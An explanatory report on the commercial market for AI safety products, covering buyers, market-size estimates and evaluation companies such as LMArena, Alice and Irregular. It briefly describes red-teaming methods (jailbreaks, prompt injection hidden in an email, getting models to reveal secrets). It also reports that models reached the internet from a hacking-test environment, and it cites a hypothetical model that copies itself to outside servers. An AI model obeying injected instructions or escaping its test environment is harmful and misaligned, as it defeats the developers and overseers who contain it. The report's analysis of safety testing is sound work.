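# The market for AI safety products and the for-profit companies that sell them

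## What AI safety companies sell, who buys it, and why markets undersupply it

AI safety companies sell ways of finding, preventing or paying for the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause. Some test a model before its release. Others monitor it in use, study its inner workings, check whether its maker follows stated rules, or insure against its failures. They sell to frontier developers ("developers"), companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general models. They also sell to deployers, the much larger group of organisations that use other companies' models in their own products or work. The British government uses "AI assurance" as an umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are.

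The market for AI safety products is young. Safety work developed in grant-funded nonprofits and AI developers' own research teams, and proposals for companies had appeared by 2023. Late that year, Eric Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* described eleven kinds of business that a founder might start, from subscription red-teaming to software for examining a model's internals. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company, and left because he was concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. He argued that investment could take an organisation further than donations and would attract people whom nonprofits did not. By analogy with finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. He also noted that companies selling evaluations would have to compete with nonprofits that offered them free.

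### The products

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means attacking a model or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to find failures before someone else does. Buyers receive a report of the results and sometimes the test itself, which they can rerun on the next version.

Monitoring software records what a model or agent does while in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A guardrail checks inputs or outputs and blocks any that break a rule. Both are services that run continuously alongside the buyer's model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, content filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

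Interpretability means understanding a model from its internal workings rather than its outputs alone. Buyers get software, or a specialist's analysis, that links an output to the computation that produced it. Verification tools provide evidence that a model has a particular safety property. In practice, these methods still rely on assumptions and seldom perform competitively, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

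An audit is an outside examination that ends in a formal opinion on whether a company or a system meets stated criteria. The buyer can show that opinion to a regulator or a customer.

Insurance pays the buyer if an AI system causes a loss that the policy covers. Certification gives the buyer a mark showing that it met a published standard when inspected. The two products complement each other because an insurer can make certification a condition of cover.

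### The buyers

Developers are few and rich. Ho's impression in 2023 was that red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling were all they wanted from outsiders, which made for a small market with large contracts. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it uses outside testers because they help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. Six months later, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company again described such tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. A developer therefore buys credibility as well as information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, adds that a developer may lack the data or expertise to do its own testing in highly specialised or classified fields.

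Deployers want AI systems that work and don't harm their reputation. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that most of them seek assurance to limit reputational risk. Specialist sellers' main customers included companies in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where such checks were already routine. DSIT's research also found that 94% of the British businesses surveyed were familiar with performance testing, but only 35% with red-teaming. Even willing buyers may struggle to choose well because the quality of the services on offer is unclear, as the UK government acknowledged in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

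Insurers want to know how likely a claim is and how to make it less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists their tools: premiums that vary with the client's risk, monitoring, conditions of cover, and refusal to pay when a client breaks the terms. All of these require evidence about the client's systems, which the insurer can buy or make the client buy. American car insurers also jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund his research.

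Governments want evidence for enforcing the law and protecting the public, and they are the only one of the four kinds of buyer with a general duty to people who aren't party to the sale. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the European Union's AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender for technical help in assessing general-purpose models, with separate lots for dangers such as cyber offence and loss of control. A consortium led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member of the consortium, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.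 Britain has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

### A test worth buying that nobody buys

Existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI scientists from several countries. If so, besides better tools, someone needs a reason to pay for the tools that already exist. Economists usually explain the lack of such a reason by an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the price.

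In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model, and an evaluator offers a test for $2 million, including the necessary repairs. The work would cut the chance of one serious accident by one percentage point. That accident would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $5 billion, so the work would reduce expected losses by $1 million for the developer (1% of $100 million) and $50 million for everyone else (1% of $5 billion). The total benefit to society is $51 million, but the developer does not buy the test because it would spend $2 million to save $1 million.

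The people who stand to gain $50 million would struggle to pay for it together. They are millions of strangers, and none of them knows whom the accident would hit. Each would rather the others paid, and none can run a test at the developer's offices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general form of this problem, in which private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

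Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put the problem into a formal model. A developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be. Novelty, ℓ, raises the algorithm's usefulness, u(ℓ), but also its expected harm, σ²(ℓ), and its development cost, f(ℓ). With N households as users, the developer maximises

[u(ℓ) − σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ),

while a planner who cared about everyone would maximise

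[u(ℓ) − (N + 1)σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ).

The only difference is the factor N + 1. The developer is harmed along with its users but counts only the harm to itself. The planner counts the harm to the developer and every household, and so prefers a less novel algorithm. In a second version of the model, the developer can first try the algorithm on a small group to learn how harmful it is. It does so only if σ²(ℓ) is greater than u(ℓ), and otherwise releases the algorithm to everyone at once. The model shows the direction of the developer's error but doesn't estimate its size.

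Reducing the most severe risks could bring society enormous benefits, but any one developer would capture only a tiny share of them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that people would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If that risk were spread over two decades, spending around 5% of output a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, provided the spending worked. In most scenarios in his fuller model, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

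### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

Markets readily supply some kinds of safety. A company whose chatbot leaks its customer database pays for the clean-up, and one whose agent botches a month of invoices has to redo them, so both have reason to buy guardrails. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because most of the victims would have had no part in the purchase.

Trout sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers and by the size of the harm. A customer who acts on a model's faulty advice suffers a small harm, while a company whose hired coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform may suffer a very large one. Both are customers, so they can question the seller, pay less or leave. Those options aren't available to a stranger whose copyrighted work a model reproduces, or to the victims in Trout's most extreme case, where a model still in testing copies itself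 to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout concludes from the economic literature that market pressure can partly substitute for the courts when customers bear the harm. Where rival products are close substitutes, companies may even spend too much on safety to win each other's customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar split in a model where one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the provider may spend too little. The provider's safety work reduces every client's losses, but it bargains with each client over fees and keeps only part of the gain. Safety can therefore be undersupplied even when paying customers bear all the harm. The analysis covers only routine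 errors and excludes catastrophes.

This affects how to read totals of safety spending. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. A reader replied, from experience at work, that much of the $67 billion already went on reliability, security, monitoring and data protection, and Apart agreed. Those measures mostly protect the buyer.

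A single incident can fall on both sides of the line, since a leaked database hurts the people whose records were in it as well as the company that held them. The distinction also affects what work a safety company does. In a reply to Ho, a member of the evaluator Apollo Research imagined a start-up that sets out to test the riskiest models, then notices how many companies with ordinary systems would pay well for tests of their own applications.

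### What could change the developer's sum

Each row below changes one thing in the invented example and leaves the rest alone. All the figures are invented too.

| Change | Assumption | Developer's sum, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer counts only its own losses | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Law | Skipping the test carries a 30% chance of a $10 million fine | 1 + 3 − 2 = +2 |
| Liability | Courts make the developer pay a tenth of other people's losses | 1 + 5 − 2 = +4 |
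| Insurance | The insurer takes $1.5 million off the premium for a tested model | 1 + 1.5 − 2 = +0.5 |
| Customer demands | A contract worth $4 million in profit requires the test | 1 + 4 − 2 = +3 |
| Reputation | A good public result brings in $0.5 million of extra profit | 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 |

Anything worth more than $1 million to the developer would change its decision, and $1 million is only 2% of the test's value to everyone else.

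A law that binds every developer also removes some of the competitive pressure to cut testing, an advantage the table leaves out. Testing takes time, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not, so a test can cost it well over $2 million. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work (summarised by UChicago Harris, 2026). As more companies enter, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Relief from this pressure may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. But a developer that only wants to avoid the fine will look for the cheapest test that satisfies the rule.

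Liability would add the missing $50 million to the developer's calculation, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose courts held the developer responsible for the full $5 billion, and it had $80 million left after its own losses. The test would then save it $0.8 million in expected damages (1% of $80 million) on top of the original $1 million, so it would still refuse to pay $2 million for the test. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. For a large developer, the limit matters only in a large catastrophe, when outsiders stand to lose the most. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, liability alone produces the best outcome for society only if nothing caps what developers owe. With a cap, liability comes close to that outcome when regulators also require testing and tests are cheap. A proposal in Lawfare would instead make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic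 damage beyond what any one of them could pay. Victims would still have to prove who was at fault, which may be hard when developers, application builders, deployers and users are all involved.

Insurance replaces a rare, huge bill with a yearly premium. If the premium falls when a model passes a test, the developer benefits at once. But a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay, so Trout argues that governments would have to require catastrophe insurance. Insurance also gives the client less reason to take care, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than make up for that.

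Customers can require a test in the contract. techUK, the British technology trade association, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. Purchasing departments focus on their own company's losses, so these terms will usually cover leaks and failures before they cover dangers to the public.

Concern for reputation motivates developers to invest in safety most when people can tell whose system failed. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the failure of a single AI system is easy to trace to its developer, but a failure that emerges from several interacting systems may have no obvious culprit. A disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident might also turn the public against the whole industry. Careful developers would then suffer along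 with careless ones, so each has less reason to pay to protect a reputation it shares with its competitors.

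## How large the market is, and how it is measured

Official statistics don't record sales of AI safety products. Statisticians normally group companies by industry code, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* explains that AI has no code of its own in Britain. Anyone measuring the market must therefore decide which products count as safety products and estimate their share of each seller's business, and either step can change the total several times over.

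The most transparent estimate covers Britain. Frontier Economics produced it for DSIT and summarises the work in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. DSIT published the results in November 2024, but Imperial College London dates the underlying study to May, so the figures describe the market in early 2024 at the latest.

### The British count

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), a measure of economic output. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. Another 225, few of them frontier developers, built AI systems themselves, and 182 were diversified firms. DSIT called the remaining 33 "in-house adopters", which suggests that the total includes some work that was not sold to outside customers. DSIT excluded charities, universities and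 research institutes because they don't sell commercial services.

DSIT sorted what these firms supply into two groups: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and consulting, training and help with setting up internal procedures. Both groups cover much more than testing for dangerous capabilities. They would include, for example, a company that checks recruitment software for bias and a consultant who teaches a bank's staff how to document their use of AI.

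The 84 specialists contributed £0.36 billion, or 36% of the total. The other £0.65 billion came from 440 firms that also do other business. DSIT's main report doesn't break that sum down by company size, though 60% of all suppliers were small or medium-sized. Most of the £0.65 billion probably came from companies that build AI, because they and the specialists together employed 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, or two to three people each.

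That matters because DSIT found that these companies were also major consumers of assurance, and its main report doesn't separate the checks they sell from those they carry out on their own products. For independent companies that sell AI safety, £0.36 billion is a better guide to the size of the market than £1.01 billion, although it still includes services such as bias audits and compliance advice.

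DSIT left the details of the economic method to an annex by Frontier Economics. The consultancy's earlier work for the Open Data Institute (ODI) shows how to count firms in an industry that has no industry code. The ODI's *Data assurance market* describes how Frontier used software to read more than two million British business websites, along with news, social media and company records. UK government advisers later reported that the search found 890 firms with 30,000 staff in data assurance. The government's studies of the whole AI sector also identify companies from their websites and other sources, using language models, and their methods are officially experimental.

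If Frontier Economics counted AI assurance firms in a similar way, its count would depend partly on how companies describe themselves. It might include a consultancy that adds "responsible AI" to its website and miss a specialist that uses different words. DSIT compared its 84 specialists with the 17 that a government study had found in 2023 and concluded that the market had grown significantly, but the increase may be partly due to a different search or a broader definition.

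According to Computer Weekly, the government's 2024 study of the AI sector found 1,265 companies doing "AI security". That is more than twice the number in DSIT's entire assurance market. The government also has a separate *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*. A company that sells guardrails against malicious prompts could reasonably be counted in any of these three markets.

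### What gross value added measures

A company's gross value added (GVA) is the value of what it produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from other companies. This is roughly the sum of its wages and profits. If an evaluator has revenue of £1 million and pays £300,000 to a cloud-computing company and outside contractors, its GVA is £700,000. Economists prefer GVA for measuring an industry because adding up revenues would count the £300,000 twice, once for the evaluator and once for its suppliers.

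Revenue can be much larger than GVA. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, British AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion in 2024 and GVA of £11.8 billion, or about 49% of revenue. In 2022, GVA was 35% of revenue. If AI assurance firms fell within that range, £1.01 billion of GVA would correspond to revenue of roughly £2.0 billion to £2.9 billion. This is only an illustration, since firms that mostly sell their staff's time tend to buy less from other firms, so their GVA is a higher share of revenue.

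The two measures are easy to confuse, partly because DSIT's own summary gives the £1.01 billion figure without naming the measure. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, mistakenly reported in *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) that the 524 firms were generating "revenues of just over £1bn". Neither measure shows how much British organisations spend on assurance, because both include work for foreign customers and exclude purchases from foreign suppliers.

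GVA also doesn't measure quality. A company that sells a worthless test adds as much to the total as one that sells a good test if both pay the same wages and earn the same profit. This is a practical concern in a young market. According to DSIT, the World Privacy Forum, a research organisation, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics.

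### What the projections assume

DSIT also estimated that possible demand exceeded the market's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. This gap is measured in revenue, so it can't be added to the £1.01 billion of GVA, and it doesn't represent orders that customers have placed. Frontier Economics gave four reasons for the shortfall: buyers and sellers have unequal information, assurance benefits people who don't pay for it, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate.

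The best-known projection puts the British market at £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035. It assumes that growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remain. The market was £1.01 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow about 18.5% a year for 11 years. Young industries often grow quickly from a small base and then slow down, so five years of early growth is weak evidence about the following decade. But a new law requiring testing could push growth far above the past rate.

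techUK (2024) reported that the market could reach over £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed", which reverses the assumption. A reader of that version would think that £6.5 billion was the reward for successful policy, when Frontier Economics had calculated it as the result of past growth continuing.

In September 2025 the UK government raised the figure for 2035 to £18.8 billion in its roadmap for third-party assurance, on the condition that barriers to wider AI adoption are removed. This implies growth of about 30% a year from the same starting point. Ministers were inconsistent about how firm the number was, giving it as "over" £18.8 billion in the roadmap's foreword and "as much as" £18.8 billion in a statement dated the same day (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

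The projection for 2035 almost tripled in under a year without a new count of the market. The roadmap repeated the 2024 figures of 524 firms and £1.01 billion. It also attributed to the 2024 analysis an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining how these related to the 524. The smaller number may exclude foreign companies with British offices, or firms that only check their own systems. In 2026 techUK was still quoting the 2024 figures for output and employment.

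### Forecasts for sale

Market research firms also publish worldwide figures. New Market Pitch, which sells market briefings to founders and investors, estimates a $5.5 billion "AI safety market" for 2026 in *What is the latest update in the AI safety market?*. Global Insight Services' *AI Safety Tools Market Analysis and Forecast to 2035*, which costs $4,750 for a single user, puts "AI safety tools" at $4.2 billion in 2025. Much larger sums have appeared in connection with *Assuring growth* (2024), a paper that analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank.

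| Source | Name of the market | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch | AI safety market | $5.5 billion in 2026 | Evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring, guardrails and governance, but not general cybersecurity or compliance |
| Global Insight Services | AI safety tools | $4.2 billion in 2025 | Software, hardware and services, including bias detection and privacy protection |
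| Social Market Foundation | AI assurance | $276 billion in 2030 | Safety, security and reliability of AI products |
| DSIT | AI assurance, UK only | £1.01 billion of GVA in 2024 | Consulting, training and technical tools |

These figures measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. Even New Market Pitch and Global Insight Services, whose figures appear to agree, define the market differently, and the match is a coincidence. Global Insight Services attributes 48% of demand to bias detection and tools for explaining models' decisions, and its report profiles OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, none of which mainly sells safety tools. New Market Pitch counts explainability tools only when a buyer uses them to reduce risk.

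The two estimates then diverge because their growth rates differ. New Market Pitch assumes growth of about 25% a year, which would take its market to roughly $41 billion in 2035, while Global Insight Services forecasts $11.5 billion for that year. The Social Market Foundation's figure of $276 billion for 2030 is about 20 times New Market Pitch's forecast of $13.4 billion for that year. The think tank also suggested that Britain could gain over £18 billion a year by 2030. DSIT's £1.01 billion would reach only about £2.8 billion by then if it grew at the same rate as in the £6.53 billion projection.

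Global Insight Services is also inconsistent about growth. It gives an annual rate of 11.5%, but ten years at that rate would turn $4.2 billion into about $12.5 billion, not $11.5 billion. Its market summary calls North America the "highest growing region" but describes both Europe and Asia-Pacific as the fastest growing.

New Market Pitch checks its $5.5 billion estimate by assuming that safety captures 2% of a projected $300 billion in AI spending. That would make the market worth $6 billion, so the company reasons that its estimate looks conservative. But it gives no evidence for the 2%, and a 1% share would yield only $3 billion, making the estimate look inflated. New Market Pitch also reports that estimates of the 2024 market for AI governance alone run from $176 million to $890 million, because analysts disagree about definitions. If they differ fivefold over one part of the market,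 a precise total for the whole deserves little confidence.

### The comparison with IT security

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluator Apollo Research, has suggested that AI safety could come to resemble IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of IT spending. The comparison has some appeal because companies once treated security as an afterthought and now buy it routinely from a large industry. British cyber security firms had revenue of £14.7 billion and 69,600 staff, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026).

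AI companies' revenue is what their customers spend on AI, so the British figure of £23.9 billion for 2024 can serve as a base. The government's sector studies now extend to 2025, but the 2024 figure matches the year of the assurance estimate. Safety spending at 5–10% of that base would be £1.2 billion to £2.4 billion a year.

If compliance advice and bias checks count as safety, as they do under the broad British definition, Britain's AI safety market had probably reached 5–10% of the size of its AI sector by 2024. The gross value added of AI assurance was equal to 8.6% of the AI sector's, and that of specialist assurance firms alone was about 3%. These ratios are rough because some firms appear in both totals. There is no sign that spending on severe risks rose to match, so a 5–10% share may not represent a great change.

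The revenue base is uncertain too. According to Computer Weekly's account of the sector study, dedicated AI companies earned £4.9 billion of the £23.9 billion, and diversified companies earned the rest. If only the dedicated companies' revenue is counted, 5–10% is between £245 million and £490 million.

None of these estimates shows how much safety spending addresses severe risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The table below therefore uses three invented values for that part of the £23.9 billion base.

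| Safety's share of AI spending | Total | If 1% bears on severe risk | If 10% does | If 50% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £478 million | £5 million | £48 million | £239 million |
| 5% | £1,195 million | £12 million | £120 million | £598 million |
| 10% | £2,390 million | £24 million | £239 million | £1,195 million |

The results range from £5 million to nearly £1.2 billion, a factor of about 250. With New Market Pitch's projection of $300 billion for AI spending, the same assumptions give a range from $60 million to $15 billion. The assumed share of safety spending that bears on severe risk accounts for a factor of 50 in each range, and safety's assumed share of AI spending accounts for only a factor of five. A breakdown of what customers buy would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the total for judging whether the market will reduce severe risks.

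IT security is also a poor guide to that breakdown, because companies buy it mainly to protect themselves. The comparison is therefore most plausible for guardrails and monitoring, and least plausible for tests of catastrophic risks, which mostly benefit people outside the company. A security budget also usually includes the wages of a company's own security staff. If AI developers keep doing much of their safety work themselves, they could spend heavily on safety and still leave only a small market for outside sellers.

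### Which numbers deserve more trust

Audited revenue is the best evidence that a company sells something, because an outside accountant has examined the records. But many start-ups publish no revenue, and large companies seldom report AI safety products separately. Acquisitions make these sales even harder to measure, because a large buyer can easily include them in a much broader total. In December 2025, for example, Red Hat, a large software company, bought the guardrail specialist Chatterbox Labs, according to New Market Pitch.

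Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is weaker evidence. It is a company's current subscription or contract income expressed as a yearly rate, usually without an audit. A start-up that bills $100,000 in subscriptions in December can announce ARR of $1.2 million, even if it had no customers before December and loses half its subscribers in January. ARR is at least based on customers who have agreed to pay. It is more convincing when the company discloses how many of them renew and whether it has counted free trials or unsigned contracts.

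A funding round shows what investors will pay for a share of a company. If an investor pays $15 million for 10% of an evaluator, the deal values the whole company at $150 million, whether it has large sales or none. The investor may expect a new law to create demand, or hope that a bigger company will buy the evaluator. The $15 million will pay for staff and computing, so the evaluator can expand for a time without selling anything. A round is good evidence that the company can afford to keep working, and that someone who has studied it expects a return.

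Funding totals also depend on single deals and on how the market is defined. New Market Pitch counted $159 million of investment in AI safety companies in the last quarter of 2025. Of this, $150 million went to LMArena, a company best known for ranking models by users' preferences. New Market Pitch's own list of events dates that deal to 6 January 2026. The remaining $9 million came from a single round. New Market Pitch found no standout financial results from any company in the market for the same quarter.

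Market forecasts are the weakest evidence of sales, since they combine an uncertain starting figure with a guess about growth. DSIT's £1.01 billion estimate is more useful because its main categories, measure and growth assumption are public, so readers can see that most of the total came from firms that don't specialise in assurance. Vendors' forecasts and funding rounds can also influence each other. New Market Pitch treats fundraising as a signal of how the market is doing and sells its analysis to investors, who may then use it to justify the next round. Rising forecasts and larger rounds may therefore reflect the same optimism, even if sales have not changed.

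## Selling model testing to AI developers

Companies that test models for frontier developers provide some of the clearest evidence that safety-related work can earn substantial revenue. LMArena reached annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Alice (2026), which attacks models to find their weaknesses, announced in August that its annualised revenue was close to the same level. Neither figure reflects safety testing alone, because LMArena mainly measures which models' answers people prefer, and Alice also protects social networks from harmful content.

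### How an engagement runs

Evaluators and developers usually keep their contracts confidential, so outsiders learn about the work mostly from the companies' own descriptions. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, would not tell Bloomberg which models his company had worked on (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*).

An engagement starts when the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, often before releasing it. The two sides must agree which version the evaluator will test. Testing with the safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who defeated them, while testing with them on measures how hard they are to defeat. If the developer changes the model afterwards, the results may not apply to the released version.

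The evaluator then runs its tests or attacks. Irregular, an Israeli company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, specialises in hacking. It checks whether a model can find security holes, get past defences or otherwise help an attacker, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Alice's researchers concentrate on making models break their own rules. They try to get a model to reveal secrets, ignore instructions or take unauthorised actions, as Calcalist reported in *Alice raises $140 million at $700-800 million valuation*. One method is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Another is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

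The evaluator reports its findings, and the developer decides what to fix. According to Globes' Hebrew edition, the results let Alice's clients adapt their defences to the model and to the data, permissions and tools connected to it. A second round of tests can show whether the fixes worked, but only if the evaluator uses new attacks. Suppose 80 of 1,000 attacks succeed at first, and only five of the same 1,000 succeed after the fixes. The developer may have just trained the model to recognise those attacks. If 60 of 1,000 new attacks succeed, the model has improved only a little.

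A summary may appear in the model's system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer chooses what goes into it. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, counts 11 recent system cards that cite it, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). Developers publish a new card with each major model, so the 11 could come from only three or four customers. A citation shows that a developer used Gray Swan's work in some way, perhaps by running one of its benchmarks in-house, but not what the developer paid or whether the results changed the model.

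Testing can also cause accidents. A test of hacking ability asks a model to attack computers, so the evaluator has to cut the test environment off from the internet. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had reached the internet from Irregular's environment, as Globes reported in *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*. Irregular accepted part of the responsibility, blaming a misconfigured internet connection on its side combined with a particular setup in its customers' software. Experts told CNBC that monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests. Companies that test hacking ability therefore have to pay for secure infrastructure and constant supervision as well as skilled researchers.

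### What developers pay for

Prices are mostly secret, but how the companies charge is partly public. Visitors to LMArena's website compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Developers pay LMArena more as they run more prompts and collect more votes, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. LMArena is now called Arena, which is also the name of Gray Swan's attack competition.

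Revenue from usage is less predictable than revenue from subscriptions. A rate of $100 million a year means that LMArena's customers used about $8.3 million of its services in a month. If several of them were preparing to release models that month, the next month could bring in much less. When LMArena announced its January funding, it called its revenue an "annualized consumption run rate", which is more accurate than "annual recurring revenue". LMArena also has to run the models it evaluates for customers. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that part of the $150 million it raised was to pay for that computing. Its profit may therefore be a small part of its revenue.

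Vals AI writes and sells its own tests. Its co-founder, Krishnan (2026), explained in *Series A* that the company works with specialists in fields such as law, banking and medicine to choose realistic tasks, then scores models on questions it keeps private. According to Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*, customers pay for private sets of tests, live scoring and connections that run the tests automatically as software changes. Inc. Russia reported that Krishnan compares a developer that pays Vals to a student who pays the College Board to sit the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The comparison is imperfect because the College Board has so many customers that losing one student to another exam would hardly affect it.

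Developers also buy data. Design Arena, a younger company than LMArena, sells them private evaluations, records of users' preferences, launch-day benchmark results and analysis of a model's weaknesses, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. Its public website is free. Preference records can help a developer train its next model, so they may be worth buying even if it doesn't want an independent opinion.

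Alice combines software with the work of researchers and engineers who deal directly with clients. Gray Swan sells Shade, an AI agent that attacks other models automatically, and runs a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people have attacked models. Link gives no prices for either. Projects that depend on researchers' time need more researchers whenever sales grow, while a second customer can use the same software at little extra cost.

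### What the companies' figures show

All five companies are private, and their figures come from their own announcements or from press reports.

| Company | Latest funding | Valuation | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | $150 million, January 2026 | $1.7 billion | $100 million, annualised | Roof and Drew; Constantin |
| Irregular | In talks, September 2026 | $1.5 billion, not final | No figure | Globes |
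| Alice | $140 million, August 2026 | $700 million to nearly $1 billion | Nearly $100 million of ARR | Alice; Dina |
| Vals AI | $40 million, August 2026 | $400 million | Eight times that of 2025, amount not given | Krishnan |
| Gray Swan | $40 million, May 2026 | No figure | No figure | Link |

Alice's revenue is the hardest to interpret. The company started in 2018 as ActiveFence and spent years helping internet platforms find fraud, extremism and other harmful material. It still does that work, and it changed its name only in January 2026. It has not published how much of its revenue comes from AI, only that its AI business grew by more than 500% in two years, to at least six times its earlier size. That growth is consistent with AI making up almost any share of its revenue. For example, AI could now bring in $20 million a year, up from about $3 million two years ago, or $80 million, up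 from about $13 million.

Other evidence suggests that both businesses are substantial. More than 150 of Alice's roughly 400 employees work in its AI security laboratory, and Globes' Hebrew edition described AI as one of the company's main sources of growth. Alice also claims to protect more than three billion people on platforms including Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon, and a moderation business of that size probably still earns a good deal. Google appears among Alice's customers for both kinds of work, so even a full list of clients would not show how revenue is split between them.

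Alice also sells guardrails and simulated attacks to deployers, so not all of its AI revenue comes from developers. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for half of the $100 million and that half of that AI revenue comes from developers. Alice would then earn $25 million from model testing, or about $3 million from each of the eight leading developers it claims as customers.

In January, Alice's *The "Secret Sauce" Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026) claimed that the company protected "7 of the 10 largest AI foundation models". By August the company was claiming eight of the ten top laboratories. Neither announcement lists the ten, and one laboratory can make several models, so the change from seven to eight doesn't prove that Alice gained a customer.

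Alice's announcement didn't include a valuation, and the reported figures differ. Schwartz told Bloomberg that the round valued the company at close to $1 billion, while Calcalist put the figure at $700 million to $800 million. *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026), published by Globes, cites sources who put it at $800 million. A company can be valued before or after new investment is added, so Schwartz's figure may include the new $140 million while Globes' excludes it. Together, $800 million and $140 million make $940 million, which Schwartz could fairly call close to $1 billion, but nobody involved has confirmed this explanation.

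Depending on which figure is right, investors valued Alice at about seven to ten times its ARR. In January, investors had valued LMArena at more than 50 times its annualised revenue of just over $30 million. They may have expected LMArena to grow faster, or they may have seen much of Alice's income as mature moderation work. Schwartz said in January that Alice didn't need to raise money, according to Calcalist's *ActiveFence rebrands as Alice, shifting focus to AI model security*. Seven months later, the company raised enough to double its total funding.

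LMArena's sales are better evidence of demand from developers. The company launched its first paid product in September 2025, passed $30 million in annualised revenue by December and reached $100 million six months later. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. But these customers want to know whether people like a model's answers, and a popular answer can still be dangerous. LMArena's success therefore shows that developers will pay outsiders to measure their models, but it is weak evidence of how much they will pay for tests of severe risks.

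Vals AI reports that its revenue has grown to eight times its 2025 total, but it doesn't give either amount. The wording could mean that it has already earned that much or that it is now earning at that yearly rate. Inc. Russia reported that Vals had grown from 8 employees to 25 in less than a year and planned to hire another 10 to 15. Vals built its business on testing whether models are commercially useful, and most of its tests measure how well they do professional work. In August 2026 it moved some way towards severe risks by adding a group of "Frontier Risk Benchmarks", which cover cyber attacks and "RSI", an abbreviation that usually stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI.

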